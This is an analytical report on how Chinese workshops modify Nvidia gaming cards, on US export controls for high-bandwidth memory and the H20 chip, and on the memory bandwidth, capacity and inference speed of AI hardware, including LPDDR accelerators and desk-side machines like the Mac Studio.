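| | RTX 4090, 24 GB | Rebuilt card, 48 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, 4 bits (19.1 GB) | Fits, at most 53 tokens per second | Fits, at most 53 tokens per second |
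| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits (38.9 GB) | Does not fit, about 2 to 4 tokens per second | Fits, at most 26 tokens per second |
| 13 billion parameters, 16 bits (26 GB) | Does not fit | Fits, at most 39 tokens per second |

The speeds are upper limits, calculated from a bandwidth of 1,008 GB/s. GPU Lab gives 900 GB/s for its version, which would lower them by about a tenth. For the 70-billion-parameter model on the smaller card, the calculation assumes that the 15 GB that don't fit in the card's memory are read over the PCIe bus at 32 to 64 GB/s. The rebuilt card doesn't speed up a model that already fitted, but it makes the 70-billion-parameter model roughly six to thirteen times as fast.

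The card's memory also limits the length of the text. Loading the 70-billion-parameter model leaves about 9 GB for the key-value cache. At the cache size Patel and Singh give for Llama 3 70B, that holds about 27,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of the 128,000 that some newer models accept.

A server with eight ordinary RTX 4090s has 192 GB of graphics memory in total, while one with eight rebuilt cards has 384 GB. That is enough to hold the weights of a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at 4 bits, which take up 335.5 GB. The cards would still have to exchange results over PCIe, which slows them down, but an operator could serve a very large model from one machine without any chips that Nvidia sells for data centers.

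### The RTX 5090 and a doubtful 96 GB card

Workshops moved on to the 32 GB RTX 5090 soon after its release in January 2025. The card is too fast to export freely to China, so Nvidia prepared a weaker version, the RTX 5090 D, for that market. A Shenzhen company called CT still had enough of the full-speed cards in 2025 to supply whole assembly lines, according to a Tom's Hardware report on a video of the work. Its workers tested each card, rejected the faulty ones and moved the chip and memory to slimmer boards. TechRadar describes robotic arms and automated soldering in the same video.

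The cards presumably came through smugglers and middlemen. Reviewers at Gamers Nexus spent three weeks following that trade through Shenzhen, Hong Kong, Taipei and other cities, and bought a smuggled card, as they explain in the Online Journalism Awards' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*.

In October 2026 the Hong Kong site HKEPC published footage of another factory, with hundreds of RTX 5090s being converted. The memory apparently stayed at 32 GB, according to iXBT's *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* (2026), so the factory was doing the same kind of conversion as in 2023, with a newer chip. Tom's Hardware guesses in *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* that Chinese factories convert "probably thousands" a day. Two thousand a day would be 730,000 a year, and footage of a few hundred cards in one building is not enough evidence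 for that.

Tom's Hardware partly blames the conversions for the shortage of RTX 5090s in US shops, but also reports that Nvidia has stopped making the card and is probably using the chips for more profitable professional cards. TechRadar's *You can't currently order a Tinybox with Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jeff Fisher denied the company had discontinued the card. If Nvidia is diverting any chips, the shortage is a poor measure of how many cards end up in Chinese workshops.

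Several sellers also claim to have added memory to newer cards. According to Maruccia's *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*, a Chinese repair technician said in December 2025 that RTX 5080 cards with 32 GB, double the normal amount, were already common. In September 2026 the manufacturer Shenzhen Suqiao offered a 96 GB RTX 5090 on Alibaba for $3,888, while Nvidia was charging $16,000 for its own 96 GB card, the RTX Pro 6000. At 4 bits per parameter, 96 GB would hold the weights of a model with about 190 billion parameters.

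The 96 GB card is possible in principle, because the RTX Pro 6000 uses the same chip design with 32 memory chips of 3 GB. But Suqiao listed an older memory type that comes only in 2 GB chips, so 32 of them would give 64 GB. It also listed a data rate too low for that memory type. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* treats the memory type as a warning sign but gives the company some credit for its ten years in the business. Hardwareluxx's *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* found no independent test of the card.

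A second offer followed in November on Goofish, a Chinese marketplace for used goods. The seller would deal only with companies and required a confidentiality agreement. His photograph shows only one side of a board, with sixteen 3 GB chips, or 48 GB in total, according to iXBT's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 получила 96 ГБ памяти*. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) reports that VIK-on thinks the board is from an RTX Pro 6000. If he is right, someone put a gaming chip on a professional card rather than tripling a gaming card's memory. The 48 GB RTX 4090 remains the largest conversion that independent reviewers have taken apart and tested.

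### Nvidia's own limits on gaming cards

Nvidia has tried to keep gaming cards out of data centers through its license, its hardware and its support. Its gaming driver license bans data-center use, except for blockchain processing, but the ban is only a contract term. The driver doesn't check whether it is in a data center, so to enforce the ban Nvidia would have to find a Chinese operator and take it to court. The converted cards run on the same drivers.

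The hardware limit is harder to get around. The RTX 3090 had a 112.5 GB/s connector for NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between graphics processors. Nvidia left NVLink off the RTX 4090 in 2022, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the time that the company needed the space on the chip for other things. A workshop can't restore the link with a new board because the chip has no circuits for it. Nvidia also left NVLink off the L40S, a data-center card, so a card without it isn't necessarily a gaming card.

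Nvidia has also deliberately limited the AI speed of some gaming cards. In October 2026, hackers removed one such limit from three generations of these cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that the license ban also restricts access to technical help and warranty service for cards in data centers. This deters large companies that expect Nvidia to replace failed cards, but hardly affects a small lab that bought a card with a transplanted chip and no official warranty.

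### The IAPS forecast

IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* examines how much computing power China could gather this way. The study almost certainly dates from 2024, since it supports a budget request for the 2025 fiscal year and treats GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a future model. IAPS simulated how many high-end gaming cards a Chinese buyer could acquire by 2035, and used published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing to estimate how well the cards would train models. It ran three scenarios.

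| Scenario | How the buyer gets cards | IAPS's view |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke stricter rules | Likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy on gaming cards doesn't change much |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would probably react; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, with smuggling to make up some of the difference | What better policy could achieve |

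According to the simulation, a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and better enforcement would cut the number to roughly a third. Gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and offered three to six times the theoretical computing power per dollar. But IAPS estimated that data-center chips would be about three times as fast at training large models in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. A million gaming cards would therefore do the work of about 330,000 data-center chips in 2025 and 200,000 in 2035.

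IAPS concluded that such a stockpile could be used to quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and within five years to train a model with as much computation as IAPS expected GPT-5 to need. The stockpile would still fall short of the leading developers, and would provide about a fifth or less of the computing power that IAPS forecast from China's own AI chips. IAPS therefore treats gaming cards as a supplement whose importance depends on how well China's chipmakers do and whether Chinese companies can smuggle data-center chips or rent them abroad.

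The workshop reports can't confirm or refute the totals. At its December 2023 pace, the factory in the Financial Times report would have needed about two years to convert 100,000 cards, so a handful of such factories could reach IAPS's lower range within the decade. But nobody has published a count of the factories or the cards they finish, and a manager has reasons to exaggerate to a journalist. The simulation's totals depend on assumptions about prices, imports and enforcement, and aren't evidence that anyone is building such a stockpile. The customers the factory managers described were small and separate, and a hundred labs with a thousand cards each can't train the models that one owner of 100,000 could.

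Some of the assumptions are out of date. The baseline assumed legal imports, but Nvidia doesn't officially sell the RTX 5090 in China, so the cards in the videos are closer to the smuggling scenario. Gaming cards' price advantage has also shrunk. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, and by October 2026 the cheapest versions from other manufacturers cost $8,500 in the United States. A data-center chip would have to sell for $85,000 to cost ten times as much.

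In January 2026 the US government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 data-center chip to China under license, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Wherever those licenses lead to deliveries, buyers have less reason to use gaming cards.

IAPS seems to have been right that the speed gap would grow, and perhaps too cautious about how quickly. The A100 has about twice the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090, while Nvidia's Rubin chip, from 2026, has about eleven times that of an RTX 5090. Memory bandwidth is only one part of training speed, so these ratios don't translate directly into IAPS's figures of three and five times. But it is the part that the workshops have not been able to improve, since the extra memory chips on a 48 GB card share the connections of the original twelve.

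## December 2024–2025: Controls on high-bandwidth memory, and chips built without it

Chinese workshops could double a gaming card's memory, but they could not make the memory faster. Chinese companies that design their own data-center chips also needed fast memory, and they bought it abroad. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On December 2, 2024, the US government restricted sales of HBM to China. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this restriction first among eight major changes made that day.

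### Why BIS restricted memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasons for restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). When processors get faster, memory has to keep up, or the processors sit idle until data arrives. Almost all advanced chips for AI data centers therefore use HBM, and BIS considered it critical for training models and running them at scale. Chinese-designed chips relied on imported HBM, so BIS expected a restriction to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips.

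The rule added a paragraph, 3A090.c, to the chip entry of 2022. It also applies to HBM that foreign companies, including the Korean makers, produce with US technology. Exporters need a license to ship HBM to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS presumes approval if the buyer and its parent company have their headquarters outside those places, and otherwise presumes denial. License Exception NAC, which lets exporters ship RTX 4090s after notifying BIS, isn't available for HBM, because BIS feared that buyers would divert the memory into chips for training AI models. The same rule restricted some of the equipment for making HBM, such as machines that etch the deep, narrow holes for the vertical connections through a stack.

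According to IFP, a US think tank that favors stricter controls, plans for the rule leaked nearly six months before it came out, and Huawei used that time to stockpile about a year's supply of HBM.

### Memory bandwidth density

BIS had to define HBM by a measurement, since a maker could otherwise rename its product or depart slightly from the industry standard. The measurement is

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in square millimeters

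A license requirement applies to memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimeter, whether or not they follow the official HBM standard. The area is that of the stack, or of the package if the stack comes in one. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production was above the limit.

BIS limited bandwidth density rather than bandwidth per stack because a chipmaker could have stayed under a per-stack limit by replacing one fast stack with two smaller ones. It had added performance density to the chip rules in 2023 for the same reason.

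The rule text doesn't list values for particular products. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* estimates them by assuming that a stack covers 100 to 125 square millimeters. The table uses the same assumption for HBM, and common package sizes for GDDR7 (12 by 14 millimeters) and LPDDR5X (12.4 by 15 millimeters).

| Memory | Bandwidth | Area | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
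| HBM3 stack | 819 GB/s | 100–125 mm² | 6.6–8.2 |
| HBM2E stack | 461 GB/s | 100–125 mm² | 3.7–4.6 |
| HBM2 stack | 307 GB/s | 100–125 mm² | 2.5–3.1 |
| GDDR7 chip, as on the RTX 5090 | 112 GB/s | 168 mm² | 0.67 |
| LPDDR5X package, 32 bits wide | 34 GB/s | 186 mm² | 0.18 |

GDDR7 and LPDDR5X are far below the control's limit. A GDDR7 chip would need three times its present bandwidth to reach it, and even the fastest speed in the GDDR7 standard, 192 GB/s per chip, gives only 1.1 GB/s per square millimeter. The LPDDR5X package would need about eleven times its present bandwidth. BIS intended this gap. It describes ordinary consumer memory as a different kind of product that makers don't optimize for bandwidth in the same way.

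Memory bandwidth density separates the memory types cleanly, whereas TPP put a $599 gaming card in the same range as data-center chips. However, the type of memory doesn't always match the type of product. In 2019, AMD sold a gaming card with 16 GB of HBM2, the Radeon VII, and BIS expected some HBM to end up in consumer electronics. A temporary license, valid until the end of 2026, lets HBM go to any country once it is built into a product that isn't itself on the list of controlled chips and computers.

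The Bureau of Industry and Security also allows some shipments of older HBM. Its *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* covers memory with a density below 3.3, which by the estimates above includes HBM2 but not HBM2E. The exception is for chip companies that have their products assembled in China. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, the chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the shipment must go straight to the assembly plant. The finished chip generally has to stay below the 3A090 limits. If the plant doesn't belong to a US or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter can't ship more memory until it has explained the discrepancy, and it has 60 days to report one it can't explain.

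### HBM that is already on a chip

The controls in 3A090.c apply to HBM sold by itself. They no longer apply once a manufacturer has mounted the HBM beside a processor in one package, as long as the package's main function is processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered the existing limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density sufficient for those packages. HBM attached to a chip that only controls the memory still counts as HBM, so adding such a chip does not avoid the controls.

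Those limits do not measure memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the control on weaker data-center chips begins. Its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. It therefore needed no license under 3A090, even though it carried 96 GB of HBM3 with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. The H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia could not sell to China, has 80 GB and 3,350 GB/s. Chinese companies could buy six stacks of HBM3 mounted on an H20, although they could not buy the stacks separately.

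### Why memory matters more for running models

Shortly before the government acted on the H20, IFP argued against the chip, saying it was slow at training but about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. That matches the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, as one would expect if bandwidth determines inference speed.

With Llama 3 70B at 4 bits, an H20 generates at most 114 tokens per second for one user and an H100 generates 96, so a 1,000-token answer takes 8.8 seconds on the H20 and 10.4 on the H100. The H100 processes prompts faster, because it does 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, compared with about 148 trillion for the H20. A 10,000-token prompt needs 1,400 trillion operations, which take 9.5 seconds on the H20 and 1.4 on the H100. With these peak figures, the H20 is faster overall only if the prompt is less than about twice as long as the answer. It is therefore faster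 when a reasoning model works on a short question, but slower when someone pastes in a long report and wants a summary. A data-center operator with both kinds of chip can process prompts on the H100 and generate answers on the H20.

Another reason IFP worried about inference is that developers now use it to build models as well as to serve customers. They run existing models to produce training data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, requires the model to write many answers for every round of training. Reasoning models also produce better results if they generate more text before answering. If IFP is right, a rule based only on arithmetic speed misses an increasing part of the work that matters for a leading model. The argument is limited because training still includes steps that depend on arithmetic speed and on links between chips, although the H20's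 links carry 900 GB/s, as much as the H100's.

IFP proposed two ways to close the gap:

- Restrict any data-center chip that comes with HBM that would need a license if sold separately. This would reuse the existing definition of HBM, but a chip with very fast GDDR would escape it.
- Add memory bandwidth to TPP and performance density as a third measure of the chip itself. IFP considered this more flexible, because BIS could adjust the threshold over time.

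If a rule measures memory bandwidth directly, a low enough threshold would also cover the fastest gaming cards, which have high bandwidth even though they don't use HBM.

### The license requirement for the H20

On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia that the company needed a license to export the H20 to China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies based there. According to Nvidia (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that achieves the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". On April 14 the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

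BIS used its power to inform a company directly that certain exports need a license, rather than publishing a rule with a formula and a threshold. Such a notice takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) reports that the government also restricted AMD's MI308, another chip made for China. The public wording clearly covers a chip with the H20's 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The phrase "combination thereof" could also cover a chip with less memory bandwidth but faster links, though Nvidia's announcement gives no number for that.

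The stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP had made the same argument, citing the size of Chinese orders. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. About 2,700 H20s in one place meet the US definition of a supercomputer, so the three companies would have needed some 500 separate sites to stay within the rules. IFP also calculated that Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, which the company may have trained on H20s, would have taken at least four months to train without exceeding the supercomputer limit. This evidence is circumstantial, since Tencent had not disclosed the training time, but the size of the orders alone makes it hard to believe that the companies would spread the chips across 500 small sites.

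Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and orders that it could no longer use, and later put the actual charge at $4.5 billion. The strict form of the restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the U.S. government signaled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales in return for licenses. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April.

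The United States still allows Nvidia to sell the H20 to approved Chinese companies, along with the more powerful H200, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes both chips, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the company didn't say how much of this came from each chip. The H20's share was probably small, because the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth and does arithmetic almost seven times as fast, so a buyer with a license for the H200 has little reason to choose the H20.

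On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The H20 is therefore still legal to sell there with a license, but Nvidia is not selling it for now.

### Nvidia's cards with GDDR

While the H20's future was uncertain, Nvidia prepared a server card without HBM for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. It is a reduced version of the RTX Pro 6000 professional card, with 84 GB of GDDR7. Press reports in August 2025 gave its bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s, just under a limit of 1,400 GB/s that they attributed to the April requirement. If the reports are right, the government's actual threshold was about a third of the H20's bandwidth, much lower than Nvidia's announcement had suggested.

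A threshold that low also affects gaming cards. The RTX 5090 D, which Nvidia had released for China in January 2025 with reduced AI speed, still had the full 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced it with the RTX 5090 D V2, which cut the bandwidth to 1,344 GB/s and the memory from 32 GB to 24 GB, presumably to get under the same limit. The V2 generates text at most three-quarters as fast as the original and can't hold models as large. For running language models, Chinese buyers had lost much less with the RTX 4090 D, which was only a little slower than the RTX 4090 at processing prompts.

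The RTX Pro 6000D sold poorly. In September 2025, press reports said that several large Chinese technology companies had tested samples and decided not to order. The tests showed that it was slower than an RTX 5090, which smugglers sold for less than half of the 6000D's price of about $7,000. That result is plausible because the RTX 5090 has 28% more memory bandwidth, but the speed advantage matters only for models that fit in its 32 GB, less than half of the 6000D's memory. Soon afterwards, according to further reports, China's internet regulator told companies to stop testing and ordering the card, so its sales are weak evidence of how useful it would have been.

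The H20 reportedly cost $10,000 to $12,000, or $104 to $125 per gigabyte of memory. The RTX Pro 6000D was cheaper by that measure, at about $83 per gigabyte, but it cost more for its memory bandwidth, at $5 per GB/s compared with $2.50 to $3 for the H20.

### Accelerators with LPDDR

Some Chinese AI cards had used other types of memory instead of HBM for years. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, launched the MLU370-X8 with LPDDR5 in 2022. Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo, a card for running models, uses the older LPDDR4X. Both cards predate the HBM control, so neither was a response to it. The Atlas card attracted attention outside China in 2025 because it offered 96 GB for less than $2,000, or about $20 per gigabyte.

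The table shows these cards next to Nvidia's, with figures from the makers' specifications and, for the RTX Pro 6000D, from press reports.

| Card | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | HBM3 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 42 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | GDDR7 | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | 17 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 D V2 | GDDR7 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | 56 |
| Cambricon MLU370-X8 | LPDDR5 | 48 GB | 614 GB/s | 13 |
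| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | LPDDR4X | 96 GB | 408 GB/s | 4 |

The Atlas card has two separate processors, each with 48 GB of memory and 204 GB/s of bandwidth, so a model running on one processor gets only half the card's total bandwidth. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits in one processor's memory and generates at most about 6 tokens per second there. If software divides the model evenly and both processors work at the same time, the limit is about 12. For an RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 GB, the limit is 26 to 29, depending on how tightly the software packs the weights.

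Companies outside China that could buy HBM have also chosen LPDDR. In October 2025 Qualcomm announced the AI200, a data-center card with up to 768 GB of LPDDR, and Intel announced a data-center graphics processor called Crescent Island with 160 GB of LPDDR5X. Both are for inference, where some customers care most about memory capacity and cost. A rule that identified data-center hardware by its HBM would miss both products.

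### How far LPDDR can replace HBM

Each LPDDR package is slow, so high bandwidth requires many of them. Matching the H20's 4,000 GB/s would take 117 of the LPDDR5X packages in the density table, covering about 220 square centimeters of circuit board, or 36 GDDR7 chips covering 60 square centimeters. The H20's six HBM stacks cover about 7. The processor also needs a connection to every package, and its edges have limited room for connections. In practice, designers stop far short of the H20's bandwidth. Apple's M2 Ultra, which has an unusually wide connection to its LPDDR, reaches a fifth of it.

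How much this matters depends on the number of users. If each card runs Llama 3 70B at 4 bits and each user has a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, each user needs a 1.3 GB key-value cache. To generate one more token for every user, the card reads the 35 GB of weights once and each user's cache once. The number of users is limited by the card's memory capacity and by how much data it can read in the time available.

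| Card | Speed for one user | Users at 10 tokens per second each | Users at 20 tokens per second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 110 tokens per second | 46 | 46 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | 39 tokens per second | 37 | 26 |
| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | 11 tokens per second | 4 | 0 |

These figures are upper limits based on memory alone. They assume that the Atlas card's two processors share the work perfectly, and the H20 would serve fewer than 46 people at 20 tokens per second in practice, because serving that many would take nearly 90% of its peak arithmetic speed. The differences are still large. The Atlas card's LPDDR is a cheap way to hold a model for one person, who would get 11 tokens per second, which is slow but faster than most people read. A company with many customers would need twelve Atlas cards to replace one H20 at 10 tokens per second. At $2,000 each, they would cost $24,000,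 about twice as much as the H20, and draw up to 1,800 watts, compared with the H20's 400.

Mixture-of-experts models help a single user more than a company serving many users, because a chip that handles many conversations at once has to read much more of the weights for each round of tokens. This makes desk-side machines with LPDDR more practical than one would expect from their bandwidth, and it is why large AI services still pay for HBM.

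According to IFP, Huawei's Ascend 910C data-center chip, which uses HBM, reportedly has about 60% of an H100's inference performance, and Huawei may have had enough parts in stock for only about a million of them. When Huawei presented its next chips in September 2025, it kept HBM, now of its own design, rather than switching to LPDDR. The first of these chips, the Ascend 950PR, was to have 128 GB of memory and 1,600 GB/s of bandwidth, which is less than half of the H20's bandwidth but almost four times that of the Atlas 300I Duo.

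## 2025: Single machines that hold models of hundreds of billions of parameters

Apple also chose LPDDR, in its case to put more memory in a desktop computer. In March 2025 it began selling a Mac Studio with its new M3 Ultra chip and up to 512 GB of unified memory, more than six times the 80 GB of an H100. Apple advertised that the machine could run language models with over 600 billion parameters entirely in memory.

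Reviewers tried this with DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released two months earlier. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of which are active for each token. Dave Lee, who runs the YouTube channel Dave2D, used a 404 GB, 4-bit version. TechRadar's *Apple Mac Studio M3 Ultra workstation can run Deepseek R1* reports that macOS lets the graphics processor use only 384 GB by default, so he manually raised the limit to 448 GB. AppleInsider's *Heavily upgraded M3 Ultra Mac Studio is great for AI projects* reports that the Mac generated 17 to 18 tokens per second, roughly three times as fast as most people read, and drew 160 to 180 watts.

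The 512 GB version cost $9,499. Hardware Corner (2025) calculated that a buyer would need 17 used RTX 3090 cards just to hold the weights. The cards would cost around $13,000 and draw over 4 kilowatts at the site's assumed 250 watts per card.

### Why the Mac reaches only half its ceiling

The 4-bit file averages 4.8 bits per weight because it also contains scale factors and usually some weights at higher precision. The active weights therefore come to about 22 GB per token. At the M3 Ultra's memory bandwidth of 819 GB/s, the maximum speed for one user is 37 tokens per second. Lee's result is a little under half of that, at about 57 milliseconds per token, of which reading the weights accounts for only 27.

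Arithmetic accounts for little of the rest. The 37 billion active weights need about 74 billion operations per token. Willison gives the M3 Ultra's peak as 26 trillion operations per second in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, and at that speed the operations would take 3 milliseconds.

A more likely cause is the fixed delays on every token. A graphics processor runs a model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and each takes time to start and finish. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes the same problem in data centers. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has enough bandwidth to write over 3,000 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model. With short prompts, the fastest result from conventional software was 256 tokens per second.

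Delays should matter most for models that read little data per token, and measurements by Javat and Kazakov fit this. They ran a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model at 4 bits on an M3 Ultra and on an M4 Pro, which has a third of the bandwidth. The table compares their results with the calculated ceilings.

| Model | Chip | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens per second) | Measured | Share of ceiling |
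|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, dense | M3 Ultra | 39 GB | 21 | 13.1 | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, dense | M4 Pro | 39 GB | 7 | 5.1 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1, 37 billion active | M3 Ultra | 22 GB | 37 | 17–18 | 47% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, 3 billion active | M3 Ultra | 1.7 GB | 485 | 49.1 | 10% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, 3 billion active | M4 Pro | 1.7 GB | 162 | 52.3 | 32% |

The M3 Ultra takes about 20 milliseconds per token on Qwen3-Next, and only 2 of those are for reading weights. If the other 18 milliseconds were the same for DeepSeek R1, each token would take 45 milliseconds, or 22 tokens per second. That is close to the 21 that Hardware Corner reports for DeepSeek V3, a model of the same size, with a very short prompt. The estimate is rough because Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek R1 have different numbers of layers.

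The M4 Pro's small lead over the M3 Ultra on Qwen3-Next is odd because the M4 Pro has much less bandwidth. Javat and Kazakov suspect that the M3 Ultra, which is two chips joined together, loses time when a model fetches scattered experts across the joint. They also point to improvements in the newer M4 design, but they tested neither explanation.

Speed also falls as the conversation and its key-value cache grow. SomeOddCodeGuy (2025), in *M3 Ultra Mac Studio 512GB prompt and write speeds for Deepseek V3*, published the cache sizes in llama.cpp, a popular free program for running models. The cache takes about 5 MB per token of text, fifteen times what Llama 3 70B needs, presumably because llama.cpp did not yet use DeepSeek's compact cache. At 12,700 tokens the cache is about 64 GB, so the Mac must read 86 GB for each token it generates and can't exceed 9.5 tokens per second; SomeOddCodeGuy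 measured 6.7.

At that rate, a conversation of 32,000 tokens needs a 165 GB cache, which doesn't fit in the 512 GB machine alongside the 406 GB of weights. Software has since improved. In a later community benchmark, oMLX's *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the Mac ran a newer model from the same family with 32,768 tokens of text in 382 GB, at 12.8 tokens per second.

### Strix Halo, DGX Spark and RTX Pro 6000

AMD and Nvidia released their own hardware for running large models at a desk in 2025. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, code-named Strix Halo, is a chip for laptops and small desktops. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a small box built around its GB10 chip, which other makers also sell in their own boxes. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 is a 96 GB professional card for workstations.

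The table's figures for the AMD and GB10 machines come from Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026). The power figures, the RTX card's figures and the remaining prices come from makers' specifications and retailers. Arithmetic speed is the peak for general 32-bit calculations, except for the Mac, where it is Willison's figure.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Power | Launch price |
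|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB LPDDR | 819 GB/s | 26 | 160–180 W, measured | $9,499 |
| AMD Strix Halo | 128 GB LPDDR | 256 GB/s | 14.8 | up to 120 W, chip | $1,999 (Framework Desktop) |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB LPDDR | 273 GB/s | 30 | 140 W, chip | $3,999 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 GB/s | 125 | 600 W, card | about $8,500, without a computer |

None of the three rivals can hold DeepSeek R1. The two small computers can hold models of up to roughly 200 billion parameters at 4 bits, and the card can hold somewhat smaller ones. Five RTX Pro 6000 cards could hold R1, but they would cost about $42,500 and draw up to 3,000 watts. For models that fit on one card, the RTX Pro 6000 is by far the fastest of the group because it can read its whole memory 19 times per second, while the others can read theirs only about twice.

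The RTX Pro 6000 has a TPP of about 8,000, well above the 4,800 limit. The DGX Spark has a TPP of about 2,000, and the exclusion for products not sold for data centers presumably covers it. The Mac has the lowest TPP, about 830, although it is the only one of these machines that can hold a 671-billion-parameter model.

AMD's chip and the DGX Spark generate text at about the same speed, as expected from their bandwidths, and HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* found them "neck and neck". AMD claims its chip generates 1.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the DGX Spark on four models. The figure comes from AMD's own test, but it is roughly what one would expect if the two machines are equally fast and AMD's costs about half as much.

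### Controlled comparisons

Tom's Hardware compared an M4 Max Mac Studio with the Strix Halo and GB10 machines, all with 128 GB of memory, by running the same three 4-bit models on each in llama.cpp. The M4 Max has twice the memory bandwidth of the GB10, so one might expect it to generate text twice as fast.

It did so only on Gemma 4 12B, a small dense model, and even there the lead was 1.8 times. The lead was about 1.5 times on gpt-oss-120b, a large mixture-of-experts model, and only about 1.25 times on Qwen 3.6, which has 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters active. This order matches the table above, with the gain from bandwidth shrinking as the model reads less per token. The M4 Max was 2.26 times as fast as Strix Halo on Gemma, slightly more than its bandwidth advantage, so its graphics processor or software must also have helped.

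In the same tests, the M4 Max was slower than the GB10 at processing prompts. On Gemma it was no faster than Strix Halo, the cheapest of the three.

The choice of program could change these results. *SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured one 35-billion-parameter model on an M4 Pro at 40 tokens per second in llama.cpp, 49 in Apple's MLX and 67 in EXO, a program for running models on Macs. Two of the researchers work for EXO Labs, which makes EXO, though the benchmark code is public. If the M4 Max gains as much from a faster program, Tom's Hardware understated its lead.

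Javat and Kazakov compared Apple's chips with Nvidia's gaming cards. They used prompts of up to about 500 tokens, generated 256 tokens on each machine, and averaged three timed runs after two warm-up runs. They ran each model in the format that the machine's owner would probably choose, so the number of bits per weight varies.

| Model | RTX 5090, whole model on the card | RTX 5090, part of the model in ordinary memory | M3 Ultra, 96 GB, 4 bits |
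|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 30 billion parameters | 151.3 (6 bits) | not needed | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 46.5 (3 bits) | 2.3 (4 bits) | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion | 76.1 (2 bits) | 4.7 (4 bits) | 49.1 |

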